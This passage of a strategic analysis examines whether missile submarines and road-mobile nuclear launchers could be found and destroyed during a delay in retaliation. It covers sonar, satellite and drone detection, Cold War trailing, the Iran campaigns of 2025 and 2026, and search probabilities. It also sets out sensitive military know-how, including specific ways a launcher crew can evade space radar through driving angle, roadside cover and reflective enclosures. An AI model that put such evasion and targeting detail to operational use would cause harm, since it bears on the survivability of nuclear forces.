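A submarine's steel slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field, and existing sensors can detect this from about 1 km away. The distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor would need to be 216 times as sensitive to reach 6 km, the range some people claim for new quantum sensors. Stefanick adds that decoys could easily fool a sensor that sensitive.

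Short range would matter less if the sensors were cheap enough to use in large numbers. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes Chinese tests of a quantum magnetic sensor carried by a drone. A drone flying at 200 km/h and sensing 1 km to each side would search 400 km² an hour. A thousand could cover the area where China's missile submarines patrol, roughly three million square kilometres, in under eight hours. That would be a serious threat if nothing interfered, but the drones would have to fly over defended waters for hours, and wrecks and iron-rich rocks would set off false alarms.

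Other signals are weaker still. A submarine's electric field can be detected only within tens of metres, and Stefanick sees no advantage in measuring the submarine's gravity.

A moving submarine also disturbs the water above it. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine near the surface raises waves 0.1 to 0.2 metres high. A radar satellite might detect them if it focused on a small area, but its operators would already have to know where the submarine was. When the satellite scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A missile submarine can patrol for weeks at a speed of 5 knots (about 9 km/h) and a depth of 100 metres, and it then produces no detectable surface waves.

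Wakes can also change the water's temperature and saltiness, or the pattern of plankton on the surface. American and Soviet scientists have studied these effects with radar since the 1970s. Stefanick finds no evidence that anyone can use them to follow slow, deep submarines across an ocean.

Lasers can reach below the sea's surface, and Chinese scientists have proposed a satellite that would use one to study the upper ocean. Stefanick estimates that a satellite in low orbit, which passes over 7,000 metres of sea each second, would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses. At one joule per pulse, that would take 2 kilowatts of laser light, a fifth of the power of a small laser weapon, and would examine only a narrow line of water. Clouds would block the beam, and they cover between half and nearly four fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

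Satellites are much more useful for watching ports. They can show which submarines are at the pier and detect one travelling on the surface, so an attacker can use them to learn when a patrol begins.

### How American submarines followed Soviet ones

On 2 March 1978, the attack submarine USS *Batfish* left Charleston, South Carolina. Its commander recalls in U.S. Naval Institute's *Ten years ago this would have gotten someone into trouble* (2009) that it went to the northern end of the Norwegian Sea and waited for the next Soviet missile submarine to leave the Barents Sea. On 17 March it detected a Yankee-class submarine and began to follow it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, *Batfish* travelled 10,369 miles while the Soviet submarine travelled 8,871, and as far as anyone knows the Soviet crew never noticed.

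The *Batfish* trail is unusually well documented because the US Navy released a report on it. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the navy released only two such reports, both heavily censored, in 2000. The navy presumably chose successes, so the reports are poor evidence of how often trails failed.

Other evidence suggests that *Batfish* was not a rare piece of luck. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) draws on newly declassified documents and interviews with senior officers. They included Admiral Jeremiah, who spoke of being able to do a "body count" of Soviet missile submarines, and Vice Admiral Mike McConnell, who said naval intelligence eventually tracked Soviet submarines consistently. Both were recalling work they were proud of, but they held posts in which they would have known.

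Long and Green, who also wrote about Canopy Wing, have made the broadest case that hidden forces are easier to find than people think. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) argues that the United States had important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles, and that most analysts greatly underestimate how vulnerable second-strike forces have been. It draws on the history of seabed microphones, arrays towed by ships and the interception of Soviet radio signals. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires the research but expects critics to object to how often it says that something was "likely" or "could" have happened. Long and Green's article is strong evidence against assuming that submarines are inherently safe, but weaker evidence that the United States could have destroyed all the Soviet ones at once.

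### Why it worked, and why it became harder

Soviet missile submarines of the 1970s were noisy. The Yankee class carried fairly short-range missiles, so its submarines had to leave the Barents Sea and cross the Atlantic to threaten most American cities. An American submarine could wait on the route instead of searching the ocean.

It could also move faster than its target without giving itself away. The extra speed matters because passive sonar gives only the target's direction, and a quiet submarine nearby can sound much like a loud one far away. To estimate the distance, the follower moves to one side and takes a second bearing, but the target has moved in the meantime. The follower therefore has to manoeuvre more than the target, and *Batfish* travelled 17 per cent further than the submarine it was following. Stefanick considers this kind of trailing unreliable over long periods unless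 the follower can be both faster than its target and quiet.

The Soviet Union gradually removed these advantages. Americans spying for Moscow revealed that its submarines were being trailed, and Soviet engineers built quieter ones. Longer-range missiles let the Soviet Union keep its missile submarines in bastions, defended sea areas near home. According to Ford and Rosenberg, the US Navy had long assumed that the Soviet fleet would come out to fight for the Atlantic. Secret sources in the late 1970s helped convince the Navy that the fleet would mostly stay behind to guard the missile submarines. By 1982, US intelligence expected this task to occupy virtually all of the Soviet Union's two most powerful fleets.

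The US Navy responded by planning to follow the submarines into the bastions, and reportedly practised sinking them under the Arctic ice. But Admiral James Watkins, who published the strategy in 1986, had called the shallow, icy seas along the Soviet coast "a beautiful place to hide". An attack submarine there had to avoid ships, aircraft and minefields while it listened. Soviet forces could also search behind their own missile submarines for followers, a practice CIA analysts called delousing.

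Russia's newer submarines are quieter still. In 2009, US naval intelligence judged the Borei class of missile submarines only slightly noisier than Russia's new Severodvinsk attack submarine. An American general said in 2021 that the Severodvinsk was nearly as quiet as American submarines. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to follow them, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in 2022. In a war, many of these would have other tasks, such as sinking an invasion fleet.

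### Does new technology favour the hider?

Stefanick thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years, mainly because of geography. Sensors, drones and better software help both sides, but a state can use them much more easily near its own coast. It can run power and data cables to seabed microphones, send out aircraft and use active sonar freely. An intruder has to bring its equipment a long way and keep it quiet.

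Stefanick thinks the same applies to AI. A fixed sensor records the same water for years, and the sensor's owner knows where its ships were at the time, so the owner can label the recordings correctly. An intruder has far less such data to train its software on.

Stefanick gives an example that favours the attacker. Five missile submarines patrol a bastion of three million square kilometres, each in its own fifth of the area, and the attacker knows the boundaries. It sends two attack submarines into each fifth. They move at 10 km/h, detect everything within 10 km, raise no false alarms and meet no resistance. The random-search formula gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine after about 180 days, but only a 77 per cent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent.

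*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI. It found that, of the technologies in the debate, only AI that processes passive sonar could improve detection. Sanchez expects that improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The study's later date matters because Stefanick's article went through security review in February 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

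If an attack submarine with AI-improved sonar software could detect signals ten times weaker than before, it would hear another submarine about three times as far away under the square-root rule above. In shallow water, where sound can spread mostly sideways between the surface and the seabed, the distance might grow as much as tenfold. Stefanick's 180 days would fall to roughly 57 days in the first case and 18 in the second. Either reduction would make a great difference in a long war, but the search would still take far longer than a few hours.

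### The case for transparent oceans

The best-known prediction that submarines will no longer be able to hide is in *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) at the Australian National University and other institutions. They estimate an 80 per cent chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s, rising to 88 per cent if methods of hiding do not improve. They expect a dense network of sensors in space, in the air, in the water and on the seabed, monitoring chemical and biological traces as well as sound.

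The figure comes from expert judgement, not a calculation of sensor range. At a workshop in 2019, the group listed relevant fields, such as batteries and underwater communication, and judged how likely progress in one was to lead to progress in another. They then read 16 sources, including a *Wired* article about Pentagon research and a paper on detecting sharks from DNA in seawater, and judged what each implied. Software combined these judgements into a single probability.

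This is a reasonable way to organise opinions about a distant future, but the answer depends heavily on those opinions. For most of its sources, the group rated it "very likely" that new sensors would be good enough to detect the next generation of quiet submarines, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The group uses "transparent" to mean that sensors may detect a large object in the water. It does not estimate the number of false alarms or whether anyone could follow five submarines at once. Norman Friedman, a naval historian who wrote for the same research project, concluded that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

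The disagreement with Stefanick is also smaller than it looks, and both sides could be right, because he is mostly writing about the period before the mid-2040s. But if AI speeds up research as much as Pimpale expects, sensors that would otherwise arrive in the 2050s might come earlier.

Some people expect them sooner. David Stupples, an electronics researcher quoted in Asia Times, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. Another Asia Times article describes AI directing a network of sensors and predicting where a submarine will go, while people supervise.

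Chinese articles that may have had official approval make the most striking claim, which is that an AI-assisted system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors, and presumably a great deal of data on how the target submarines sound. Even if the figure were right and applied independently to each of five submarines, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one survived.

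China is trying to build such a network. Horowitz describes a plan with five layers, from cables and microphones on the seabed to satellites, and an AI system known as the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine the data. Much of it is still in research and development. Horowitz regards it as a growing threat to American submarines near China, where the sensors would be. American missile submarines, however, don't need to patrol there. Horowitz also thinks a fully transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating under water is difficult.

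### Could drones do the trailing?

Underwater drones could take over the work that *Batfish* did. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will eventually be able to track American missile submarines, and that they are small and slow enough for a submarine's own sonar to miss.

Until recently, underwater drones also had too little energy to follow a submarine over long distances. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of an American drone design that, with an improved power source, could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or 2,780 km at half that speed. The Soviet submarine that *Batfish* followed covered more than 14,000 km. But distance alone is becoming a weaker objection. Horowitz gives the American Orca drone a range of 12,000 km, and says China is testing two designs about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 km.

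Noise is a better objection to following submarines with drones. Long-range drones such as the Echo Voyager, the Orca's forerunner, run diesel engines to recharge their batteries, and a submarine might hear them. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick thinks a drone with a quiet reactor would cost almost as much as an attack submarine.

Drones could instead follow a submarine in relays, each handing over to the next before its battery ran out. The next drone would have to be close enough to receive its signal. Stefanick assumes a range of 10 km, which is generous because a signal loud enough to carry that far might alert the submarine. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and repair. If AI made each drone ten times cheaper, the fleet would still cost as much as 10,000 drones do now.

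Drones would be most useful outside a submarine's base, where they would not have to search an ocean. They could wait for the submarine to leave, or try to attach a beacon to its hull. But the submarine's owner has far shorter supply lines and can inspect the hull, watch the seabed and sweep the exit route. The drones' success would depend heavily on whether the owner takes these precautions on every patrol.

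### Five fleets compared

The table combines Kristensen and Korda's counts for January 2026, given earlier, with Stefanick's estimates of patrol areas and noise. Governments do not publish how many submarines are at sea on a given day, and there is little public evidence about how noisy British and French submarines are.

| State | Missile submarines | At sea | Where they patrol | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
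| United States | 14, about 2 in long maintenance | Several | Tens of millions of km² of open ocean | Probably the quietest |
| Russia | 13, about 2 in refit | Not public | Mainly bastions, about 3 million km² | Newest class close to American levels |
| China | 6 | Usually 1 | Mainly bastions, about 3 million km² | Noisier, but improving |
| United Kingdom | 4 | At least 1 | Open ocean | Quiet |
| France | 4 | At least 1 | Open ocean | Quiet |

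The American fleet offers the strongest grounds for optimism that missile submarines would survive, because it has many quiet submarines in a vast area. Russia has nearly as many submarines but a smaller area, so it depends more on its defences.

Britain and France keep very few missile submarines at sea, but these are quiet and have a large ocean to hide in. In 2009, HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick treats the accident as a sign of how hard it is for such submarines to detect each other. Finding one by searching the open ocean would be extremely difficult, but an enemy might not need to, because all the British missile submarines use one base in Scotland and all the French ones use a base near Brest.

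Suppose an enemy has a 30 per cent chance of detecting each submarine as it leaves port and following it unnoticed. If one submarine is at sea, the enemy has a 30 per cent chance of knowing where the whole seagoing force is. If five are at sea and the chances are independent, that falls to about 0.2 per cent. Britain is more exposed than France because it has no other nuclear weapons, while France also has aircraft. In a crisis, either country could send out a second or third submarine if those submarines were ready.

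China has fewer missile submarines than Russia, and they are probably louder. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Jin class, which China still uses, was easier to detect than Russian attack submarines designed in the Soviet era. Chinese sources have rated it better than that, and later versions are probably quieter. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were "not so loud" that the United States could be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He therefore wanted American submarines to follow every one from the start of its patrol.

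Chinese officers seem worried too. Horowitz reports that internal Chinese documents describe the navy's crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. Andrew Erickson (2025) highlights an article on Chinese naval thinking that describes one proposal, to buy equipment to destroy or disrupt the American sensors. Officers asking for money have a reason to exaggerate, but their concern fits the public evidence on how noisy the submarines are. The general arguments that missile submarines would survive are therefore least reassuring for China's, although China also has silos and mobile launchers.

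### What a few more hours would add

If disruption of the command system gave Stefanick's ten attack submarines six more hours to search for one missile submarine, they could together examine another 12,000 km². The table shows the most that the extra hours could add to their chance of finding it, assuming no false alarms or resistance.

| Situation | Added by six hours |
|---|---|
| The attacker is already trailing the submarine | Nothing |
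| It is somewhere in a bastion of 3 million km² | 0.4 percentage points |
| It is in a known part of a bastion, 100,000 km² in size | 11 points |
| It is in 30 million km² of open ocean | 0.04 points |

A delay of a few hours might still help the attacker against submarines it is already trailing, because the order to attack has to reach followers that are also under water, and they may not all receive it at the same moment. If a follower has just lost contact, the extra time could help it find the submarine again, but mostly in the first hour or two.

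Six hours add very little to the chance of finding a submarine in a bastion unless the attacker has good information about where to look. China is the main worry. If its one submarine at sea were in a known area of 100,000 km², and AI let searchers detect signals ten times weaker, the chance of finding it in six hours would rise from 11 per cent to between 32 and 70 per cent. The lower figure uses the square-root rule, and the higher one assumes that sound spreads only horizontally. Disruption might also help if it shut down the radars and seabed sensors that protect the bastion, because the attacker could then send in aircraft. But those defences need not rely on the links that carry nuclear orders.

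In the open ocean, even if the searcher could hear ten times as far, the chance of finding a submarine would rise only to about 0.4 per cent. A delay of a few hours therefore poses very little danger to a British submarine that has left port unnoticed. If an enemy has followed it from Scotland, the danger is much greater, but it would be nearly as great without the delay.

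## Finding and following mobile launchers

Radar can detect a truck-mounted launcher, but not a submarine deep under water. Launchers also have less room to hide, since they mostly have to stay on roads. But buildings and trees can conceal them, other trucks can be mistaken for them, and they can move before a weapon arrives.

China has about 130 mobile launchers of intercontinental range, and Russia has at most 324. North Korea displayed 250 new short-range launchers at a ceremony in August 2024, though it may not have missiles or warheads for all of them.

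### How launchers hide

Li used published photographs to estimate that the launcher for the DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile, was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes with its missile. That was roughly the most that Chinese road rules allowed, so the launcher could use ordinary roads, not just a few specially built ones that an enemy could watch. Li suspects that the designers gave up some range and explosive power to keep it that small.

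Crews park under netting that can distort a launcher's heat signature as well as its outline. They can also put out decoys or disguise the real launcher. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to build an intercontinental missile and its launcher into a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated truck. Analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite photograph.

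Governments may be slow to use these methods. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, points out in his 2020 FPRI study of the hunt for mobile missiles that no country has ever sent all its mobile missiles out of their peacetime bases. Doing so would show that the government was ready for war, and might provoke the attack it feared. A government that hesitates for this reason could still have most of its launchers in known places when an attack begins.

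Li suggests that China should instead move a few launchers at a time in peacetime, choosing cloudy weather, and keep the warheads somewhere safe. Small vehicles would deliver the warheads when China needed them. This would reduce the risk of accidents and false signals, but a hidden launcher could not retaliate until its warhead arrived. Any disruption that delayed the deliveries would also delay retaliation, even if the launch order got through.

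### Cameras, radar and radio

Photographing the ground from space has become cheap. Fetter and Sankaran report that the American company Planet has 21 satellites that can show details half a metre across and together pass over a given place about six times a day. Planet intends to raise this to as many as 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes on average. Even then, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could travel 32 km between passes.

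Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which on average limits them to about 30 per cent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once in only 0.7 per cent of hours. An attacker would almost never be able to photograph every launcher at the same moment.

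Radar works at night and through cloud, and satellites can use it in two ways. Imaging radar combines echoes from along the satellite's path into a picture of the ground, and is good at showing parked vehicles. Moving-target radar detects the slight change in the frequency of an echo from something approaching or moving away. Radar may therefore detect a launcher whether it is parked in the open or driving away.

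Aircraft have carried both kinds of radar since the 1990s, but they cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and air defences threaten them in war. Satellites avoid both problems, but they are much further away, so they need more power or larger antennas. A Canadian satellite launched in the 2000s still detected cars moving at only 8 km/h.

Radio transmissions can also reveal a launcher's location, because several satellites that pick up the same signal can locate its source. Intercepted Soviet signals were part of Long and Green's evidence for American successes in the Cold War. Crews can reduce this risk by sending very short bursts, changing frequency or using landlines, and their government can scatter decoy transmitters around the country.

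### What it would cost to watch the roads

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated what it would take to track mobile launchers with space-based radar. The table gives Fetter and Sankaran's summary of the office's most capable design, which had 21 large satellites.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the time it could image a given area in 1-metre detail | 20–40 per cent |
| Average wait for an image | 7 minutes |
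| Share of the time it could detect fairly fast vehicles, on the most optimistic assumptions | 40–67 per cent |
| Average wait to detect them | 2.5–6.5 minutes |
| Cost to design and build | $33–46 billion |
| Cost to run for 20 years | $33–49 billion |

A wait of a few minutes is short enough to be useful, but even a fast-moving launcher would be out of view at least a third of the time. The United States would have needed 88 satellites to image an area 75 per cent of the time, and each extra satellite would have cost roughly $1 billion.

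Radar satellites have since become much smaller. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that each weigh 85 kg, cost $5–10 million and show details as small as 25 cm. But it would take about 100 of them, costing $0.5–1 billion, to survey as much ground as one of the large satellites in the 2007 design, so the cost of surveying a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. With hundreds of small satellites in orbit, though, one would pass over any given road far more often. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could watch the earth's surface persistently.

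The US Space Development Agency has begun to build military networks of many small satellites, and the US Space Force has been developing satellites that detect moving vehicles. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as it expanded its surveillance and targeting from space. These satellites are mainly for conventional war, but a rival could still fear that they would be used to find its nuclear launchers.

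MacDonald estimated that tracking mobile launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, or several billion per satellite. MacDonald simulated how well several satellite networks could detect launchers, then modelled attacks on a major power and on a weaker one. If AI made hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects, the network would cost a few tens of billions, which the United States could afford. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to protect launchers for long, and much depends on whether their crews can fool the radar.

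### Cheap ways to defeat expensive radar

Li examined a proposed American network of 21 radar satellites, each able to watch a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next one took over. The launcher in Li's analysis drives at only 20 km/h, and its crew has several simple ways to keep the satellites from seeing it clearly.

The crew can choose a road where satellites are less likely to detect the launcher. If the launcher passes three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, the buildings block the view of any satellite on that side that is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The moving-target radar also cannot detect the launcher when the satellite is more than 70 degrees above the horizon, because the launcher is then almost directly beneath it. Together, these limits reduce the chance of detection to less than one in four. Steep hills beside the road give about the same protection,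 and an avenue of trees gives almost complete cover.

The crew can also take advantage of how the radar measures movement. The radar detects only the part of the launcher's speed that is towards or away from the satellite, which is

v cos θ,

where v is the launcher's speed and θ the angle between its direction of travel and the line to the satellite. The network Li studied needed this to be at least 2.4 km/h. At 20 km/h, the launcher falls below the limit whenever it drives within 7 degrees of a right angle to the line of sight. On a straight road it can disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres. It also disappears briefly at almost every turn, and if it turns at a busy junction, the radar may not be able to tell which of the vehicles that reappear is the launcher.

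Finally, the crew can reduce the radar echo by covering the launcher with a flat-sided metal box. Its walls, tilted slightly upwards, would reflect most of the beam away from the satellite. Truck designers, unlike aircraft designers, do not have to worry about how such a shape will fly. Li calculated how many satellites the United States would need to keep the same coverage if the launcher's radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly it reflects radar) were smaller.

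| Radar cross-section | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 10 m² (no disguise) | 21 |
| 2 m² | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 2,139 |

Li concluded that the network could not follow Chinese launchers continuously if their crews took such precautions. These calculations are nearly 20 years old, and more satellites would weaken some of them. If several satellites were overhead at once, one might see down a street that was hidden from the others. But MacDonald's much later work also found cheap countermeasures, and concluded that space radar was unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles, now or in the future.

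Li found earlier that the United States could destroy 20 launchers it had already located, but that finding depended on the small size of the force. Destroying a launcher moving at 40 km/h would take 8 to 16 warheads. At that rate, destroying today's 130 intercontinental launchers would take 1,040 to 2,080 warheads, so the larger size of China's force now gives it some protection even if its launchers are found.

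### The case that launchers are losing

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2006 that the United States could already destroy all of China's long-range nuclear missiles. Li reports that they thought this would give American leaders leverage in a crisis, and estimates that China then had only about 20 long-range missiles at fixed sites. Their argument was quite plausible for so small a force, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could find 130 launchers on the road.

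Bracken argues that during the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally and reports from spies were rare. Today, an attacker can observe the same target repeatedly without being noticed by combining drones, satellites, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informers. He does not expect any one of these to be decisive, and an attacker would need AI to decide where to look next and to combine the results.

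In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks AI can now track and destroy many military targets that rely on movement to survive. He compares this with American car insurers that offer a discount to customers who install an app. The insurer can learn from the phone's data where a customer goes, how they drive after an evening out, and whether a teenager has borrowed the car.

The comparison with an insurer tracking a driver explains well why a pattern of behaviour can reveal more than any single photograph. But the driver has agreed to carry the tracker, while a missile crew can leave its phones behind. An attacker would need another source of information, such as an informer at the base or access to the army's maintenance records. Bracken takes the threat from insiders seriously. Netting and tunnels do nothing to prevent it, since an attacker whose spy knows which tunnel a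 launcher will use has little need for a satellite.

Fetter and Sankaran are more doubtful about the software. To recognise launchers reliably, software must handle odd viewing angles, camouflage and decoys. A state may never use all of its methods of deception in peacetime exercises, so the attacker cannot be sure that its software would work against them. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one truck in a thousand, it would report 300 false launchers among 300,000 trucks, more than twice the number of China's real mobile intercontinental missile launchers.

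The United States now also has to consider how to keep its own mobile launchers from being found and destroyed. Its army and marines have begun to station units with conventional mobile missiles in the Pacific, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) says it is in question whether those launchers would survive against China.

### Three hunts in Iraq and Iran

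Air forces have hunted conventional mobile launchers in war, but no one has hunted nuclear ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition led by the United States controlled the skies over Iraq for about six weeks, yet Iraq still fired nearly 90 Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but an official American survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the targets may have been decoys or ordinary trucks.

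Israel did far better in its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls it arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers on a large scale. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains that Iran kept its launchers in underground bases but had too few working air defences to protect them when they came out. Israeli aircraft could therefore hit the launchers and block the tunnels, trapping other missiles inside. Atashjameh reports that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of the launchers. Iran fired 500 to 600 missiles during the war.

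On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time for nearly 40 days. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute, quoted in The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), put the life expectancy of Iranian missile crews at days and expected it to fall to hours.

The attackers' claims suggest a very fast start and then a long plateau:

- **After one day.** A military official claimed 200 launchers, half of Iran's force, according to Jewish News' *Half of Iran's missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours*.
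- **12 March.** Israeli officers put the share destroyed at about two thirds, a figure that had barely changed despite another week of intensive strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026).
- **Late March.** A senior Israeli officer claimed more than 335 launchers, or 70 per cent of Iran's launch capacity, as Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*, reported.

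If these figures are comparable, the attackers destroyed 200 launchers on the first day and about 135 over the next four weeks, or roughly five a day. Hoffmann thinks they probably relied heavily on what they knew before the war about storage bases and the routes launchers would take. That would explain why the rate fell, because such information is most useful before the other side has moved its launchers.

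The claims may also be too high. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence thought about half of the launchers were still intact after five weeks. Israel estimated that only 20 to 25 per cent could still operate. Much of the difference arose because Israel's count of surviving launchers left out those that strikes had buried but perhaps not destroyed.

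Iran seems to have recovered some of its buried launchers. A month after the early April ceasefire, American officials estimated that Iran still had about 75 per cent of its launchers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). Days later, the newspaper's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) gave a figure of about 70 per cent and reported that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. American commanders had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so they had often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside.

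Not everyone accepts the higher figures. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, estimates that Iran lost about half of its launchers. It notes that the American commander in the region told the Senate that reports of a largely intact missile force were wrong, but gave no number. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that even in November, American officials had low confidence in their estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left.

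The table compares the three campaigns.

| Campaign | Length | Launchers reported lost | Missiles fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 6 weeks | About 80 claimed, none confirmed | Nearly 90 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 12 days | More than half, according to Israel | 500–600 |
| Iran, 2026 | Nearly 40 days | From about a quarter to about 80 per cent, depending on who counted and when | 600–700 in the first six days |

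By 19 March 2026, the Pentagon reported that Iran's missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent. That greatly helped the countries under attack, although some of the fall may have come from crews sheltering underground or saving missiles. Stewart and colleagues report that Iran still fired 15 ballistic missiles on 26 March. In early June, after the ceasefire, Kuwait reported intercepting 30 more, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. JC Post's *Iran strikes 3 oil tankers as it shows off new missile launchers* (2026) shows that Iran unveiled a new type of launcher at an underground site in November.

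The 2026 war also partly tested the idea behind the delay argument. The attackers disrupted Iran's command system while they hunted its launchers, and their strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior figures. Hoffmann thinks Iran's salvoes became smaller and less coordinated as a result, but that small units probably kept firing under authority their commanders had given them in advance. The disruption made Iran's retaliation less effective but did not create a pause in which the attackers could search undisturbed.

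### Why Russia and China would be harder

The Iranian campaigns support Bracken's view that combining many sensors can make a launcher's survival time very short. They are much weaker evidence that the United States could destroy Russian or Chinese launchers in a few hours.

One reason is control of the air. Hoffmann assumes that large numbers of drones circled over Iran almost unopposed, so they could watch a tunnel continuously and strike when something came out. Russia and China have much stronger air defences, which an attacker would need to destroy before its drones could do the same. Satellites can cross the border freely but cannot hover over a tunnel. China also has nearly six times Iran's area, and Russia about ten times.

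Conventional launchers also have to expose themselves repeatedly. An Iranian crew was useful only if it kept coming out to fire, and each launch gave its position away. A nuclear crew may need to fire only once, and it can stay in its tunnel until it receives the order without weakening deterrence. Forces searching for launchers over Iran often waited for them to reveal themselves, but forces searching during a nuclear delay would have to find launchers that were neither moving nor firing.

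Nuclear weapons would make some parts of the task easier. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher from a few kilometres away, so the attacker does not need an exact position. The attacker also would not have to save its best bombs for another war. If the war lasted only hours, burying a launcher might be as good as destroying it, because the crew would not have time to dig it out.

For this reason the Israeli count, which leaves out buried launchers, is the better guide to a short war. But even by that count, about 80 to 120 of Iran's original 400 to 480 launchers could still operate after five weeks. An air force can regard that as a success if enemy fire falls by 90 per cent, but an attacker who needs to prevent nuclear retaliation would still face dozens of launchers, any of which might destroy a city.

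### What a delay would add

Launchers still in garrison are the easiest to destroy, and the first day of the 2026 war shows how many an attacker might catch there. As with silos, a delay of minutes could help the attacker, but hours more would add little. An exception is a tunnel base that survives with its doors blocked, where a long delay might give the attacker time to strike the entrances again. The soldiers inside, though, would not need an order from the capital to start digging out.

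A delay of an hour or two could help most against launchers that have just left their bases. They are on the road, where moving-target radar can detect them, and the attacker knows roughly where they started. If the attacker has no weapon close enough to hit them at once, the delay gives it time to bring one within range, but it has to keep following them while it does so. If it had a 90 per cent chance of picking out the right vehicle after each busy junction or gap in coverage, it would have a 35 per cent chance of still following the right one after 10 interruptions and a 12 per cent chance after 20. Once it lost a launcher, the area it had to search would keep growing.

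Long-dispersed launchers are much harder to find, because they may spend most of their time under cover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 130 launchers moves for two hours once every three days, at a random time, and that satellites detect and correctly identify every launcher that moves but cannot see those under cover. If the state would otherwise retaliate after six hours, the attacker would find about 14 launchers in that time. Delaying retaliation by six hours would let the attacker find about 11 more, leaving about 105 hidden.

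That example favors the attacker, partly because it assumes perfect sensors. If the disruption also cut off the crews' orders to move, many of them would probably stay where they were, and the radar would have fewer moving launchers to detect. The crews would have to come out when the launch order arrived. In a Chinese exercise that Li describes, crews then needed about half an hour to prepare and fire. An attacker with drones overhead might catch some of them in that half hour, but the delay would already be over.

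## How many surviving weapons defeat the purpose

The delay must also give the attacker time to destroy the launchers and submarines it finds. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the earth's surface. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin 2025), a review of the RAND researcher Edward Geist's book of the same name, quotes this as an example of an unfulfilled promise of computing. Even this prediction did not include hitting the target or checking the result.

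After a sensor picks something up, the attacker has to:

1. identify it as a launcher and not a truck or a decoy;
2. pass its position to someone who has a weapon within reach;
3. get the weapon there before the target moves away;
4. confirm that the target is gone, or else start again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs five minutes to identify a target, five to pass on its position, 15 for the weapon to arrive and 20 to get a clear look at the result. Each attempt would take 45 minutes, so in a two-hour delay the attacker could complete two attempts and make a third, but would not learn the third's result in time. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could also travel nearly 17 km between the sighting and the weapon's arrival, so the attacker would have to keep watching it the whole time.

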